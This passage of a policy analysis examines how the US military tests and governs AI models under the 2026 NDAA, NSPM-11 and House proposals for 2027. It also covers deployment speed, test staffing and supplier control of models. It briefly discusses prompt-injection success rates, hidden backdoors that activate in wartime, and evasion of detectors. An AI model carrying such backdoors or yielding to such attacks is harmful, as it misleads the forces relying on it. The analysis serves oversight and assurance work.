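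Section 1533 creates a team to assess the department's AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the team has until June 2027 to finish its standard method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. If new models keep arriving every four to six months, as Elbaum estimates, a model in service when the act passed will be four to six releases behind by the second deadline. Congress also set no minimum performance standard, and it counted a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool that only a small targeting staff uses might not qualify.

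Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends a stricter form of such assessments in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The department would write acceptable failure rates into its test plans in advance and compare the results with them. Officials in a hurry would then find it harder to decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough.

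### What NSPM-11 orders and what it only permits

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions, which is close to what a detector needs when an enemy disguises a launcher.

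Some of the memorandum's measures are weaker than summaries suggest. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen lists a dedicated test range among the things the government is building. But the memorandum only asks for a plan that "should include" a range, if money is available. Similarly, partnerships with AI companies "may include" joint red-team exercises. Those partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology, for example from distillation, so the exercises might never test a military tool built on it.

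The memorandum sets firmer requirements for documents, giving officials 120 days to produce standard test methods and baseline security practices. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from adversarial attacks, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex may assign responsibility for it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. The objection is mostly fair, since the Secretary of Defense and the intelligence chiefs have to write the methods, but no single official has to confirm that a particular model passed. They also attribute the one-month deployment deadline to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

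### Which documents have appeared?

Six of the documents that bear most directly on security were due between June and October 2026.

| Document | Source | Due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security policy for the department | Section 1512 | 16 June | Pentagon staff |
| Progress update on contractor rules | Section 1513 | 16 June | Congressional committees |
| Review of current AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August | Congressional committees |
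| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | 3 September | Agencies |
| Baseline security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October | White House officials, before publication |
| Standard test methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October | White House officials, before any publication |

None of the six appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon and the White House may still have met the deadlines, because Congress did not order the department to publish its policy or reports, and some of the test methods may be classified. Basumallik and colleagues had the same problem with a steering committee on advanced AI that the Pentagon had to set up by 1 April. As of 30 June, no public source showed whether the committee existed, and the department was not required to announce it.

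The Pentagon had promised initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed this deadline and has not commented on the projects' progress.

### A proposed register of AI failures

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's May 2026 proposal that the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures in one place. Staff and contractors would have to report incidents, including some near misses, and any exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission. A paint pattern that hides launchers would count, so the programme would cover evasion even though section 1512 does not mention it.

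An official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In the most serious cases, the department would have to write a repair plan and confirm that the repairs were in place before use of the system could continue. The draft would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation and give investigators a way to obtain logs and information about the model. It would also help get red-team findings fixed.

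The programme is not law, and the Pentagon has no duty to create it until Congress passes a final 2027 act that includes it. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes two versions released that day, one from each chamber. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting on large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

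The same House draft would write the 30-day target into law for AI platforms that serve many parts of the department. It pairs the target with adversarial testing, supplier checks and a required record of each model's versions. But it asks for measurements only of how long evaluation and deployment take. An office that reports its speed to Congress every year, but not the number of flaws it found, has a reason to test less.

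Another part of the House draft would close a gap in the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, which covers weapon systems but not tools like Maven that only advise a person. The draft would require rules for software that materially influences the use of force, including software for developing targets and recommending attacks. The Pentagon would have a year to write these rules, which would cover testing, records, and what to do when a model changes.

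### Thirty days and eight vendors

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the January strategy and wrote in it that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line that Basumallik and colleagues quote. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute.

The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law, but it could presumably waive any of the tests in the Pentagon's security policy. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to have such a policy and leaves the choice of tests to the Pentagon. A federal statute does require an operational test before a major weapons programme enters full production, but a language model added to an existing tool may not count as a major programme.

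On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each vendor releases an important new version every six months, there will be 16 a year, or one every 23 days. If testers spend 30 days on each, they will usually have one or two to work on at a time. If they spent nine months on each, the length of one SABER exercise, they would have to test 12 at once.

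The Pentagon's operational test office would be a natural source of those testers. It approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress independently of the officials who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

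Halving the office halved the staff whose job is to tell Congress when a test was too easy, but it did not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. There is no public count of the remaining staff who can test a learned system. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the department had not added evaluation staff, equipment or legal capacity to match its eight vendors. The negotiated 2027 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and regional test hubs. The hubs could add places to test, but not necessarily people who know how to attack a model.

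### Why waiting can make a force less secure

A force that delays a new model keeps using the old one, which may be easier to attack. On the benchmark described earlier, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 5. At those rates, if an enemy made 100 such series of attempts a month, spending five months evaluating the new model would allow about 18 more successful attacks than switching immediately.

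Using a tool also reveals flaws that testers would never think to look for. Maven's users work in more places, and with more kinds of data, than any test office could reproduce. If they report problems promptly, engineers can start on repairs within days. Changing models frequently also makes an enemy's research outdated. Analysts who have to wait while a useful tool is evaluated will miss launchers that it would have found.

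These are good reasons to move quickly, but they depend on how soon users notice when something is wrong. Suppose the new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and a five-month evaluation would find that flaw half the time. If the flaw would corrupt 1,000 summaries before anyone noticed, skipping the evaluation costs

0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50

corrupted summaries on average. Waiting costs only 18, if each successful attack corrupts one summary. If users would notice after 100 summaries, skipping the evaluation costs five, and it is safer to deploy at once.

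Users will quickly notice gibberish, but they probably won't notice a report missing from a summary or a backdoor that activates only in wartime. Everyday use therefore exposes ordinary faults quickly but is a poor way to find those an enemy has chosen because they are hard to see.

### Why deployment may have outrun evaluation

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building the means to test the AI systems that followed. The Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, so a single thorough test could serve for years. But a language model does many tasks and changes constantly, so testers have to test it repeatedly.

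They also argue that weak evaluation will eventually slow adoption. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will discover its failures for themselves and stop trusting it. They expect AI to remain confined to a few enthusiastic offices unless the department invests in people, policy and infrastructure. On this view, the 30-day deadline will slow the adoption it is meant to speed up.

Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but the models tested are now several generations old, and the benchmark measured accidental errors, not attacks. The missed July demonstrations could mean the projects were late, or that the department chose to keep them quiet. The number of Maven users also doubled in 2026, which counts against the prediction that adoption will stay narrow,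 although Maven is only one platform.

They still have the better case on deliberate attacks, because few people are available to find hidden weaknesses before an enemy uses them, and their number has not grown with the number of models. A force could reduce the conflict between speed and safeguards by deploying a new model within 30 days for tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting supply requests, and taking longer before the model affects targeting. Section 1533 moves in this direction by requiring the department to match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, but the team has until June 2027 to finish its method.

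### Who can change the model?

A test result loses much of its value if the supplier can alter the model afterwards. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

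The clause followed the dispute in which the Pentagon demanded use of the model for all lawful purposes and Anthropic kept its contract limits. Nguyen separates the question of who controls a deployed system from the question of what the government may use it for. Only control affects how easily an enemy can exploit the system. As Nguyen describes it, the dispute began over contract terms, and a term that forbids a use is different from a technical ability to switch the system off.

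A supplier's ability to change a model remotely is a risk whatever the supplier intends, because a hacker or a spy inside the company could use the same connection. But the supplier also needs a way to deliver repairs, and may want to update the safeguards around its model within hours of learning of a new attack. The memorandum allows such updates if the government approves them, but its public text does not set a rule for deciding which are small enough to install without repeating the tests.

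The government could enforce the clause by running the weights on its own isolated servers, where the company could not reach them, and checking their hash. It would then have to install every repair itself. Clearing several vendors makes the military less dependent on any one of them, but in an emergency it can safely switch only to a model it has already tested.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence relies on an internal directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and project teams to assess risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need higher-level approval. Anyone can read the directive, but the records that would show whether a project followed it are not normally public.

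NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and the alliance revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles are political commitments, and each country remains responsible for testing its own systems. NATO is also under pressure to move fast. In 2025 it bought its own version of Maven about six months after setting out its requirements, one of the quickest purchases in its history.

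China does not appear to have published comparable rules for testing military AI, so outsiders depend largely on what its defence specialists write. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles for CSET in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing, and AI systems that an enemy could hack or deceive. Such articles are weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces do, since an author may stress a weakness to win funding for research on it. But they suggest that at least some Chinese specialists see the same obstacles as their American counterparts, which complicates one argument for moving quickly, that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, as the White House states in NSPM-11.

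The table shows how much outsiders can verify under each set of rules.

| Rules | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 act | Whether a banned company wins an openly announced contract | What the security policy contains, unless the Pentagon publishes it |
| January strategy | Deployment dates that the Pentagon announces | Which tests the board waived |
| NSPM-11 | Any test methods the government publishes | Most contract terms and the classified annex |
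| House proposal for 2027 | Yearly counts of AI incidents and weaknesses | Details of each weakness |
| JSP 936 | The text of the directive | Most project risk assessments |
| NATO principles | The principles and announced purchases | Members' test results |

Much of the right-hand column should stay secret, but an enemy would learn little from how many days testers had with each model or how many test requirements the board waived. None of these rules requires the Pentagon to publish either figure. The House proposal comes closest to useful public disclosure, as it would require an unclassified report every year until 2031 that counts incidents and weaknesses and summarises the main trends and repairs.
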